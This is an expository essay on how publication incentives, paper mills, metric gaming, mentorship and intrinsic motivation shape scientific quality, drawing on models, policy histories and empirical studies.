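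chance of starting a study in each time step = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort)

false-positive rate = power ÷ (1 + (1 − power) × effort)

Power, the chance of detecting a true hypothesis, starts at 0.8. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. The table applies these rules to a careful laboratory, a less careful one and the most careless one possible.

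| Effort | Studies in 100 time steps | False-positive rate | True findings published | False findings published | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 20% | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The most careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the careful one. It even publishes more true findings, but readers cannot tell which of its results are true.

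All the laboratories start with an effort of 75. After each time step, the model closes the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories, then copies the one with the most credit from publishing among a second random ten. The new laboratory inherits its parent's effort, occasionally with a small random change, much as a graduate student takes her supervisor's methods to her own laboratory. A laboratory whose effort has drifted down a little publishes a little more, so it is more likely to be copied. Over a million time steps, effort falls to around its minimum and most published findings are false.

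Smaldino and McElreath also held effort fixed and let statistical power change. Power rose until laboratories confirmed every hypothesis they tested, a result that Smaldino and McElreath admit no real field would tolerate. They then made some studies replications and penalized a laboratory by the equivalent of 100 papers if its finding failed to replicate. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly, because the few careless laboratories that escaped being caught ranked highest.

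For *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023), Kohrt rewrote the program from its published description without looking at the original code. The false-positive rate again climbed to 0.67. The rewrite also revealed a coding error in the part of the model that let laboratories change how often they replicated each other's work. Correcting the error changed the course of the simulation but not its outcome.

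A simulation can show that such a process is possible, but not that it has happened. In this one, credit for publishing alone decides whose methods spread. Smaldino and McElreath say this is rarely true of real careers, where colleagues' esteem also matters. Their evidence from real science comes from 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences. On average, the studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve between 1960 and 2011, although statisticians complained about it throughout. Either selection or a shortage of money for larger samples would explain the lack of improvement.

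Pressure to publish has grown in some places. The evolutionary biologists hired by France's national research centre in 2013 had published 22 papers on average, compared with 12.5 for those hired in 2005.

### Cash for papers

Around 1990 the physics department at Nanjing University began paying scientists about $25 for each paper in a journal covered by the Web of Science, an international index, and other Chinese universities copied the policy. Quan, Chen and Shu collected 168 such policies from 100 universities for *Publish or impoverish* (2017). Payments ranged from $30 to $165,000 a paper. The average payment for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* rose from $26,212 in 2008 to $43,783 in 2016, while the average professor's salary was around $8,600 a year.

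Between 2004 and 2009, one professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single journal and received more than half of all the bonuses the university paid. His laboratory kept finding new crystal structures and reporting them there. Quan and colleagues treat this as a case of misdirected effort. He chose a stream of quick results because he could earn more from it than from a long project.

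They also call the bonuses a success, because the number of Chinese papers in the index grew about 17-fold between 1995 and 2013. But China's spending on research and development grew about 33-fold over the same period, and they did not test whether universities that paid more also published more.

Many universities saw the problem with paying for volume. In 2002 Zhejiang University paid $525 for a paper in a low-ranked journal and $6,000 for one in *Nature* or *Science*. By 2015 it paid nothing for papers in low-ranked journals and $45,000 for one in *Nature* or *Science*. This ended the reward for publishing many dull papers, but Smaldino and McElreath expect competition for prestigious journals to favour surprising results, which are more likely to be false.

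### Australia's formula

Australia paid universities instead of individuals. From 1995 the government distributed part of their research funding by a formula that included the number of publications, with no adjustment for quality. A journal article was worth A$761 to a university in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002 (Butler 2004, *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*).

Butler divided journals into quarters by how often other papers cited them. Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000, Australian universities' share of the world's papers rose by 28% in the most-cited quarter and doubled in the least-cited one. Australian hospitals and government laboratories, which the formula did not cover, showed no such change. New universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers did not rise any faster than before.

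That is good evidence that the formula increased output, especially of minor papers. The evidence that it harmed Australian science is weaker. Australia fell from sixth to tenth among 11 countries in citation impact between 1988 and 1993, according to Butler's earlier paper, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*. The formula cannot have caused that drop, because universities only began reporting their publications for it in 1993, although the gap kept widening afterwards.

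Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, redid the analysis with longer time series and rejected Butler's conclusion. They found that Australia's share of publications and the quality of its research had both risen. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, examines why the two sides differed so much. Part of the reason may be that Butler's own figures show growth in every quarter. If universities publish more good papers and many more weak ones, their total influence grows while their average paper gets worse. That would not explain a rise in average quality, but a longer series also gives other policies more time to have an effect. Neither side can observe what Australia would have published without the formula.

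### Buying a publication record

Scientists can inflate citation counts as well as paper counts, although it looks harder because other people have to do the citing. One popular citation measure is the h-index, the largest number *h* such that a scientist has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. To show how easily it could be inflated, three researchers invented an author, wrote six fake papers that cited their own work extensively, and posted them on a university website. Google Scholar, a free search engine for research, counted the citations, and the researchers' h-indices rose sharply. For example, a scientist with 20 papers cited six times each has an h-index of 6, and six fake papers that each cite all 20 would double it to 12.

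The impact factor, roughly the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers, has the same weakness, because an editor could raise it by pressing every author to cite the journal. Chinese universities used it in almost all of their bonus policies to decide how much to pay for each paper, although a journal's average is a poor guide to any one paper in it.

Scientists can also buy authorship from paper mills, businesses that produce weak or fabricated papers and sell places on the author list. According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, a journal editor's account, the first and last places cost most, and the price rises once a journal has accepted the paper. Buyers have a reason to care about their place, because 118 of the 168 bonus policies in China paid only the first author. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* describes how some mills also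 sell citations, which can raise a customer's h-index.

Reese Richardson and his colleagues traced how this business works in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (2025), and Richardson summarized their findings in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (2025). At the journal PLOS One, certain editors handled problematic papers far more often than chance could explain, and a group of them handled each other's submissions. An Indian company advertised a list of journals in which it could guarantee publication for a fee. When an index dropped one of those journals, the company quickly replaced it with another. Five of the journals, including *HIV Nursing*, had together published more than 20,000 papers, most of them far outside the journals' stated subjects.

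Richardson's team combined experts' lists of suspected mill papers and found that the number published each year doubles every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific papers doubles every 15. If both rates held for six years, the yearly number of suspected papers would be 16 times as large, and the yearly number of all papers 1.3 times as large. The team estimates that journals will eventually retract about a quarter of mill papers.

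The estimated growth rate may be too high. Richardson says the lists are biased towards certain fields and periods, and some of the increase probably comes from people looking harder. Nobody knows the true scale. One estimate put the share of manuscripts that came from mills between 2019 and 2021 at 2% to 46%, depending on the journal.

### Real data, worthless papers

Scientists can produce papers of little value from real data. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey covers thousands of people and hundreds of variables, and anyone can download it free. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes how a group can pair up all the variables and look for correlations that pass the usual test of statistical significance. Pairing 100 possible causes with 20 diseases gives 2,000 combinations. Even if no cause were really related to any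 disease, about 100 combinations would pass a 5% test, and each could become a paper.

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, found large numbers of papers that use this survey to link a single factor to a single disease. Such papers ignore how causes interact and do not correct for the number of comparisons. The format suits AI tools and paper mills. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, call the growth sudden and recent, and mention reports that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals.

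Readers often cannot tell from such a paper whether its authors were cheating, trying to meet a target or using a method they believed in. Honest authors resemble the careless laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model, except that with software each study takes much less work.

### Why institutions keep counting

Counting persists partly because judging research takes time, and Butler points out that senior researchers can spend only so much time on reviews before their own work suffers. Numbers are also easy to compare and defend, and anyone who opposes them has to explain what would replace them. Reviewers disagree so much about strong proposals that some of the judgement a count replaces was close to chance.

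Counting publications can also protect scientists without connections. A young scientist at a provincial university, for example, can at least point to a list of papers. Shu, Liu and Larivière (2022) report in *China's Research Evaluation Reform* that many Chinese scholars thought publication measures were fairer than peer review, which they believed was distorted by personal relationships and seniority.

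Some evaluations also find gains. Since 1989 Spain has paid salary bonuses to scientists who publish in roughly the top third of journals in their field. Output rose well above its earlier trend, as the government wanted. *Do performance‐based research funding systems affect research production and impact?* (Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo, 2019) compared 31 countries from 1996 to 2016, some of which had tied university funding to research results. These systems raised the number of papers, but only for a few years. They had a negligible effect on the share of papers in top journals and some positive effect on citations per paper.

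This is modest evidence for the systems and against the fear that they ruin research. But all three authors were affiliated with Italy's national evaluation agency, which has an interest in the answer, and citations per paper is another proxy for research quality.

### China's ban

In early 2020, health workers in Wuhan learned from an American medical journal what Chinese researchers knew about person-to-person spread of the new coronavirus. The public was furious that scientists had put international publication first. In February, China's science and education ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for papers. According to Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020), they also barred institutions from hiring or promoting people based solely on paper or citation counts.

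Chinese scientists published a record 590,649 papers in the Web of Science that year. Many of them must have begun the work before the ban, so the figure is weak evidence of the ban's effect. The ways universities got around the ban are better evidence. Shu and colleagues found universities that gave each paper a score and converted the scores into salary at the end of the year. Only 16 of 31 provincial governments issued their own version of the new policy, and none of those versions proposed a replacement for the old measures. In June 2024, Zou reported in *1m yuan rewards for papers in top journal spark debate* that two universities had each paid a team 1 million yuan ($138,000) for a paper in *Nature*.

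The universities had good reason to keep paying. The ban stopped them from rewarding scientists in one particular way, but the education ministry still used publication indicators to choose universities for a major funding program, and a famous paper also attracts students.

Some universities have since changed how they judge people. *Funding focus moving away from journal fees* (Li, 2026) reports that Tsinghua University now asks academics for up to five works that best represent them. Fudan University supports some basic research for more than ten years, and during that time scientists present their work at informal gatherings instead of being evaluated. Fudan's approach is close to what Ouchi recommended for laboratories.

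### When a measure holds up

A proxy is safer when little depends on it. Five-year survival seems to be a reasonable guide to progress against cancer, and funders do not pay laboratories according to it. The national systems that Checchi and colleagues studied mostly rewarded institutions, and their effects were small. But even small payments can cause large distortions. Australian universities doubled their share of articles in the least-cited journals when an article earned them only about A$1,000, perhaps because some passed the pressure on to their staff. Abolishing bonuses also does not stop the process that Smaldino and McElreath modelled, because the stakes in hiring remain high.

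Using several measures helps only if they are hard to inflate together. A paper mill that sells both papers and citations can raise a customer's paper count, citation count and h-index at once. Australia's formula also included research income and student numbers, and publications counted for only 12.5% of its main scheme in 1996. Universities still responded to the publication measure, probably because publishing another paper was easier than winning another grant.

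The remaining protection is to have someone who understands the work look at it, though they need not read everything. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, reproduced the 2016 model's decline and then added random audits of laboratories. They think such audits could improve quality at a reasonable cost, but so far the result comes only from simulated laboratories.

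Tsinghua's rule limits the reading in a different way. A professor with 279 similar papers can submit only five, which a committee has time to read. Judging by committee also brings back the disagreements and personal connections that made counting attractive. Li reports no evidence yet on whether committees choose better scientists.

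## How is research judgement passed from one scientist to another?

When a committee reads a professor's five best papers instead of counting 279, the result depends on its members' judgement. Scientists mostly learn that judgement by working with other scientists, and often they cannot say exactly what they learned. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell," called such know-how tacit knowledge.

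Some of this know-how is bench skill, such as how to get an experiment to work. Scientists also need skill at choosing which problems, experiments and explanations are worth pursuing, which they often call research taste. Bench skill is easier to study because an outsider can usually see whether the experiment worked.

### Copying a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. It was not expensive, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Several had tried to build one from written sources alone, but he found nobody who had succeeded. The laboratories learned by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff with a laboratory that had a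 working laser. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one also failed.

In a 2021 *Physics Today* Q&A, the sociologist Harry Collins later explained one of the problems. The laser needed a short wire between a heavy capacitor and the top electrode. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode, but people working from a circuit diagram put it on the bench because it was heavy, which made the wire too long for the laser to work.

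Visitors could also learn the wrong thing. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make, and Collins thinks it lost perhaps six months and £2,000 as a result. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

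Collins accepts that some of this knowledge was secret, not tacit. The laboratories were rivals, and one of the laser's developers told him that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." Collins also admits that he chose a new technique, which scientists could not have learned during their training, and that someone might have built the laser without help. The study therefore shows that the existing articles were inadequate, but not that no article could have been adequate. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that planned to follow it still telephoned its authors first to check the measurements, and changed the electrode material after the call.

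### Learning when to keep trying

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) describes a harder case. Physicists wanted to make mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors from a material with a very high Q, a measure of how long it rings when struck. For about 20 years a team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire, while no Western laboratory had got above about 50 million.

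In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Russian left a crystal behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow team tried 20 ways of hanging it without getting a reading above about 20 million. When they asked for help, he told them that this crystal was not as good as he had said. They still believed him, because they had watched how carefully he worked. He returned in 1999, and after 90 hours together in the laboratory in one week, they measured more than 100 million.

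Some of what he taught them was practical. He hung the crystal on a shorter thread and saved time by using a poorer vacuum for trial runs. He greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow notebooks began to record whose grease was on which thread.

The team's leader thought the main lesson was patience. When several runs in a morning gave the same reading, the team had been tempted to accept it, but the Russian would go on making tiny adjustments for days before he believed a result. Judging when to stop is close to research taste, since a scientist can reject a true result by stopping too early or waste years on a false one by never stopping.

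Collins divides tacit knowledge into five kinds. In the first four, colleagues may hide a detail, not think to mention it, find it easier to show than to describe, or not realize they are doing anything important. The fifth kind consists of abilities like speaking one's native language, which people may never be able to put into words, though philosophers disagree about this. He found no transfer of the fifth kind between Moscow and Glasgow, so most of what the visits taught could have been written down by someone who already knew it mattered. Visits were not the only route to the Russian result, since an Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had repeated it independently.

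### Choosing what to work on

Scientists could tell that a TEA laser worked because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. But when Collins visited the builders of gravitational-wave detectors in 1972, he could not tell whether their machines worked, because the builders disagreed about whether there was anything to detect. Someone choosing a research problem has even less to judge by, because nothing has been built yet.

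In his talk *You and Your Research* (1986), Hamming, a mathematician who had retired from Bell Labs, asks why so few scientists do work that lasts. He describes joining some chemists for lunch and asking them what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later he asked which of them they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important and would not lead to something important, and after that he had to find somewhere else to eat. Months later one of the chemists, Dave McCall, told Hamming that he had thought about the question all summer and was glad he had, though he had not changed his research.

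Hamming considered a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it. Time travel would be hugely valuable, but it fails this test because nobody knows how to start. The test resembles Heilmeier's question about what is new in a proposal and why it might work.

Hamming also points out that McCall went on to a distinguished career, while he never heard of the others at the table again. That is weak evidence for his advice, because someone who spends a summer thinking about a rude question may well have succeeded anyway. Nearly all the evidence on teachers has the same problem.

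### Do good teachers make good scientists?

For *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States. She found that 48 of the 92 laureates who had done their prizewinning work there by 1972 had worked under an older laureate as students, postdoctoral researchers or junior collaborators. Many said they had mainly learned standards and a sense of what matters, rather than facts. But she also found that future laureates gained more and more advantages over their careers, and a famous teacher's reputation could help a student who had learned nothing special.

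The Intrinsic Perspective's *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people* reports a more recent analysis in *Nature* that placed 702 of 736 laureates in a single academic family, linked mainly by doctoral supervision. This figure is even more striking, but it is weaker evidence that judgement is passed on, because many ordinary scientists would probably belong to the same family if it were traced back enough generations.

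*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) used data on 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. It matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who did not but had been similar until then on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. It counted only students who had graduated before the prize, so none had chosen a mentor for having won it.

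| Student's later success | Ratio before adjustment | Ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Elected to the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Achieved both, with citations in the top quarter of the field | 5.4 | 1.5 |

The ratios compare students of future prizewinners with students of the other mentors. The adjusted ratios account for differences such as the student's citations and how many students the mentor had. The adjustment removes most of the gap, but not all.

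The two groups of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests that they were about equally able when they graduated. For about ten years the future prizewinners' students did worse, averaging 28 citations a year against 37, and then they overtook the others. A university that judged mentors by their students' first five years would therefore have preferred the mentors whose students were later overtaken. Mentoring may not explain all of the difference, because students may have noticed qualities in a mentor that the 11 measures miss, and a mentor who becomes famous can later nominate former students for prizes.

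Selection alone can make a teacher look good. Suppose a department has five strong students who will each publish four papers and five weaker students who will each publish one, whoever supervises them. If all the strong students choose the same star professor, the star's students average four papers and everyone else's average one. If the star leaves, the department's average stays at 2.5.

In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2025) studied roughly 8,000 people who earned economics-related doctorates at eight elite American universities. Students of prolific advisers published more. But when they compared whole universities to see whether graduates did better when their university employed more prolific advisers, the evidence that advisers caused the success was much weaker. The evidence was strongest for the adviser's own research output.

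The best evidence that teachers matter comes from the Nazi government's dismissal of 18% of Germany's mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934, most of them because they were Jewish. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors, while many departments lost none.

Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, followed 690 students who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He compared changes in students' results at departments that had lost professors to dismissal with changes at departments that had not. The dismissals were unrelated to how good the students were, which removes much of the selection problem. He measured a department's quality by citations to its professors' papers. An increase of one standard deviation in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24%, and the chance of becoming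 a full professor by 10 points, from an average of 19%.

Waldinger's result is hard to explain by good students choosing good teachers. But the students also lost technical instruction and someone to recommend them for jobs, so the result doesn't show that losing lessons in taste harmed them. Ma and colleagues found that the most successful students worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote few papers with them, which hints that mentors pass on something broader than subject knowledge. They suggest that these students had learned how to choose and frame problems, although they did not measure this directly.

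Angrist and Diederichs found the reverse in economics, where economists whose research was close to their adviser's did better. Both studies may be right, because the results for economists mainly cover the first six years after graduation, while prizes and academy membership come much later. Staying close to an adviser's topic could help a young scientist publish quickly but limit them later. It is also possible that successful scientists find new topics because of their own ability, regardless of who taught them.

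### How a student learns to choose

In an interview for Web of Stories, a Belgian Nobel laureate compared research to a medieval craft, learned from a master and not from books, and admitted to not knowing the recipe. The usual steps are nevertheless familiar.

A supervisor often starts a student on a small project that will probably work. The supervisor makes the difficult choice of what to study, and the student learns the techniques and sees what a finished result looks like. Next the student proposes experiments, and the supervisor criticizes them. A typical criticism is that an experiment is not worth running because the student would believe the same thing whatever the outcome. Hamming's questions at lunch were the same kind of criticism, directed at people who had finished their training long before.

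Students also watch what senior researchers do with their own projects, particularly when they abandon them. Published papers rarely describe this, because scientists seldom write up work they dropped after two months. But someone in the laboratory sees the disappointing data and hears the argument about whether to continue. The Glasgow physicists learned when not to stop in the same way. Finally, the student chooses a problem, and the supervisor mostly stays out of it.

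Students need criticism because research results arrive slowly. If it takes a year to find out whether a project was worthwhile, a student learns the outcome of perhaps five choices during a five-year doctorate. If the supervisor comments on two ideas a week for 50 weeks a year, the student gets 500 judgements in that time. But nearly all of those ideas will go untested, so the student learns to predict the supervisor's opinions, which helps only as far as the supervisor has good taste.

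This also makes mentoring hard to expand. Ma and colleagues found that students did worse when their mentor had more of them, which is consistent with mentors having limited attention. Angrist and Diederichs found no such penalty for whole universities, where graduates' total output grew in proportion to the number of graduates. A university can hire more supervisors, but training one takes many years.

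### What else students inherit

Students learn their teachers' mistakes by the same route, much as careless methods spread in Smaldino and McElreath's model. A student who doubts what she is taught may find it hard to act on the doubt. *A Post Mortem on the Gino Case* (2025) recounts how Zoe Ziani, while writing a doctoral thesis on networking, came to doubt an influential 2014 paper which reported that networking for professional gain makes people feel dirty. She thought she should not use the paper, but by this account her department failed to support her. Francesca Gino, one of the paper's three authors, later faced accusations of data fraud in other work, which she denies. This is one case, told from the student's side, but it shows why apprenticeship is a poor way to correct a field's errors, since the people who teach students what counts as good work also decide whether they graduate.

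Having more than one teacher may help. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that those who combined ideas from their doctoral and postdoctoral mentors were more likely to succeed. The postdoctoral mentor mattered more than the doctoral one. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied more than 95,000 scientists, mostly mathematicians, and found that those with several supervisors did better than those with one. Students whose supervisors came from very different specialities were more likely both to do very well and to fail completely.

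Wuestman and colleagues defined success as the number of doctoral students a scientist later supervised. This measures whose habits spread, and in Smaldino and McElreath's model, careless laboratories spread their habits well. Neither study shows that students with several mentors make fewer errors.

### Can taste be written down or scored?

Written advice can pass on some research judgement. Anyone can ask Hamming's questions without having met him. Collins suggests that scientists should report how hard an experiment was, for example that the first success took 17 months and about 165 attempts, and that a new sample now takes about seven. A laboratory in Glasgow's position would then know that a week of failure means little.

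Such advice still leaves the reader to decide which problems have a reasonable attack. Collins also argued in a 2010 book, reviewed by Taber, that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to a society and not to any individual. If taste is partly collective in this way, a written account of it would go out of date as the field's interests changed, and a scientist would have to stay in touch with the field to keep up.

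Research judgement is hard to score. One approach is to ask scientists to predict the results of experiments and compare their predictions with what happened. A common score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Suppose a routine experiment works 95% of the time and an open-ended one works half the time. Someone who knows these odds exactly will average 0.0475 on the routine experiment and 0.25 on the open-ended one. A forecaster who can choose the questions can therefore get a better score by choosing routine experiments, although open-ended ones teach more.

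Asking everyone to forecast the same experiments makes the comparison fair, but somebody else has already decided which experiments were worth running. Forecasting measures one part of taste, knowing what is likely to work. In Manso's example, a perfect forecaster would know that the new method was less likely to succeed at first, but to prefer it, a scientist would also have to see what its success would make possible later.

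Another option is to have experts rate a choice. Goldreich (2012) argues in *On Scientific Evaluation and its relation to Understanding, Imagination, and Taste* that such judgements are inevitably subjective but can still be put forward as valid for everyone. He may be right, but the claim is hard to check when reviewers disagree so much about strong proposals.

A more direct test would be to have people choose between experiments, then run both the chosen and the rejected ones and compare what each led to. This is practical when an experiment takes a few hours on a computer, which makes it attractive for testing AI systems. It is much less practical when each choice is a five-year grant.

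## Why do scientists pursue a mission when nobody is checking?

Nobody runs most of the experiments a scientist rejects to check whether she chose well, and once her training ends, no supervisor criticizes her ideas every week. Many scientists still work hard on problems that matter to whoever pays them. One explanation is intrinsic motivation, the wish to do work for its own sake or for its purpose, apart from pay. Ouchi's clan depends on it, and economists have since tried to work out how much it is worth to employers and how to find people who have it.

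### Matching people to missions

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) extends the usual problem of a principal who cannot see how hard an agent works to agents who also care whether the project succeeds.

Suppose success is worth 40 to a foundation, and each extra 1 that a scientist would gain from success makes her work hard enough to raise the chance of success by one percentage point. The foundation pays her a salary that it can't take back if she fails, and it can add a bonus for success. If she cares only about money, the best bonus is 20. The project then succeeds 20% of the time and leaves the foundation 20 each time it succeeds, or 4 on average. A bonus of 10 or 30 would leave it 3 on average.

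If success is also worth 20 to her, the best bonus falls to 10 and the chance of success rises to 30%. In general:

best bonus = (value of success to the principal − value of success to the agent) ÷ 2

The bonus is zero if the agent values success at least as much as the principal does.

| Value of success to the scientist | Best bonus | Chance of success | Foundation's average gain, before salary | Chance of success if no bonus is possible |
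|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20% | 4 | 0% |
| 10 | 15 | 25% | 6.25 | 10% |
| 20 | 10 | 30% | 9 | 20% |
| 40 | 0 | 40% | 16 | 40% |

The last column applies when the goal is ill-defined, because the foundation can't pay for a success that nobody will recognize for years. The scientist then works only because she wants to succeed.

The table also shows why bonuses are easy to misjudge. A larger bonus makes any one scientist work harder, but the employers who pay the largest bonuses get the least effort because their staff don't share the mission.

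Scientists care about different missions, so an employer can gain by finding the right people instead of paying more. Suppose one foundation works on malaria and another on cancer, and success is worth 20 to each scientist in the field she prefers and 10 in the other. If each foundation has a scientist who prefers the other's field, swapping them raises the chance of success from 25% to 30% at both foundations, with smaller bonuses. Besley and Ghatak show that if scientists and employers can change partners freely, all the scientists end up with the mission they prefer. An employer that cannot find a good match can also raise effort by moving its mission towards what its staff want, though not by as much as if they had agreed from the start.

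Shared commitment makes an organization harder to change. If a new strategy raised the value of success to the foundation from 40 to 44 but lowered it for its scientists from 20 to 10, the foundation's average gain would fall from 9 to about 7.3, so the foundation should reject the strategy. Besley and Ghatak think this helps explain why public agencies resist reforms that look financially worthwhile. They expect that when a new government changes an agency's mission anyway, the agency will do worse until people who like the new mission replace those who joined for the old one.

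### The price of being allowed to publish

If scientists value something about a job besides the pay, they should accept less money to get it. The economist Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by looking at jobs that let people take part in science, for example by publishing their results. Comparing the salaries of different people is misleading because the most able scientists tend to get offers with both more money and more freedom. Suppose a strong candidate has two salary offers of 90 from jobs that allow publishing and one of 100 from a job that doesn't, while a weaker candidate has one offer of 63 with publishing and two of 70 without. The jobs with publishing pay slightly more on average (81 against 80), although each candidate would earn 10% less by choosing one.

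Stern therefore compared the job offers each person received, using postdoctoral biologists who had several before accepting one, and found that the jobs with more science paid less. The result held when he left out university jobs, but it depended on comparing each person's own offers.

Later surveys suggest that scientists vary a lot around the average. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Harvard Business Review (2015) reports that the median candidate wanted 18% more pay to take a job where they couldn't publish, while 24% wanted nothing extra. Among those most likely to go into industrial research, more than a third would give up publishing for no extra pay. Others would refuse to give it up for almost any salary.

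This fits the earlier study *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010), which found that students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science and cared more about salary. Biologists who stay on for postdoctoral work are probably the ones with the opposite preferences, so Stern's result may not hold for everyone a company could hire. But his evidence comes from real job offers, while the surveys asked people what they would do.

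Sauermann and Roach found that candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top universities, asked for more money to give up publishing. They also cost more to hire even when they could publish. An employer who insists on secrecy can save money by hiring people who don't mind it, but is likely to get less able scientists.

A scientist may also want to publish for reasons unrelated to the employer's mission. Sauermann and Roach point out in their extended abstract *The Price of Silence* that someone who publishes to advance science may accept a lower salary indefinitely. But someone who publishes to impress the next employer, out of what Holmstrom called career concerns, will soon ask for more money or leave.

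### Motives and patents

Sauermann and Cohen's *What Makes Them Tick?* (2010) examined which motives go with more inventive work, using a US government survey of 1,707 people with doctorates who did research or development in companies. In 2001 respondents rated the importance of seven features of a job on a four-point scale. In 2003 they reported how many US patent applications had named them as inventors over the previous five years. The average was 3.7, and 40% had none.

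People who scored one standard deviation higher on wanting intellectual challenge and independence had 19% more patent applications, compared with 16% more for wanting a high salary. People who wanted more responsibility had fewer applications, as did people in research who wanted job security. Wanting to contribute to society made no significant difference.

Scientists who worked about 59 hours a week had 87% more patent applications than those who worked 40, other things being equal. But controlling for hours barely changed the link between motives and patenting. Motives therefore seem to affect patenting through what people do with their time, such as which problems they choose and how hard they think. An employer could not see this from records of hours.

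The study can't show that the motives caused the patents. Much of the five-year patenting period came before the 2001 survey, so success at inventing may have led people to enjoy a challenge. However, Sauermann and Cohen found that patenting did not predict how people's ratings changed between 2001 and 2003. Companies that reward patents may also attract people who want money, so Sauermann and Cohen compared people within the same company. That comparison would still miss differences in how a company treats individual staff.

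The result on contributing to society counts somewhat against the idea that a noble mission will produce inventions. But it doesn't directly test Besley and Ghatak's model, because the survey asked about society in general, not the employer's particular aims. Patents may also miss much of what people who want to contribute to society achieve.

### When a reward discourages people

Psychologists have long argued that pay can weaken intrinsic motivation, an effect often called crowding out. If so, an organization that adds bonuses or surveillance to a motivated workforce may lose more than it gains. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, explain how this could happen even if everyone is rational. The person offering the reward may know something about the task that the worker does not, so the worker may take the offer as bad news about the task.

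Suppose a new researcher is deciding whether to take on a task that she thinks is equally likely to take 10 or 30 units of effort. Finishing it is worth 22 units to her. Her manager knows how much effort it will take. If the manager offers no bonus, she expects to spend at most 20 and agrees. If the manager offers a bonus worth 5, she may reason that nobody would pay her extra to do something easy. If so, she expects to spend 30 and gain only 27, so she refuses a task she would have accepted without the bonus. A bonus of 8 would be just enough to persuade her, but she would then turn down similar tasks that came without one.

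Surveillance can have the same effect if it makes a scientist think her manager expects her to slack. Leaving her alone can suggest that the manager thinks she is able, because a manager gains more from delegating to someone able.

This explanation holds only if the principal knows something that the agent doesn't, and is more inclined to offer rewards when the task is unpleasant or the agent is less able. The first condition often fails in research, because the scientist usually knows more than the funder. This kind of crowding out should therefore be a bigger danger for students and people entering a new field than for established scientists.

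The experiments that Bénabou and Tirole review give some support to the general claim. Edward Deci paid some college students, but not others, to work on a puzzle. In a later free period when nobody was paid, the students who had never been paid played with the puzzle more and said they found it more interesting. Other researchers found similar effects in preschool children who were drawing and in high-school students doing verbal tasks. In another experiment, small payments for answering questions from an IQ test lowered people's scores, while large enough payments did not. Programs that rewarded people for losing weight or giving up smoking did better at first and worse in the long run.

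Most of this evidence concerns brief tasks with little at stake, and none of it comes from scientists choosing research problems. It also fits other explanations. Psychologists have found that people paid to solve problems choose easier ones, but they may do so to earn more, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. And if employers offer the largest rewards where they expect people to be least willing to work, someone comparing workplaces will think rewards do harm even when they help.

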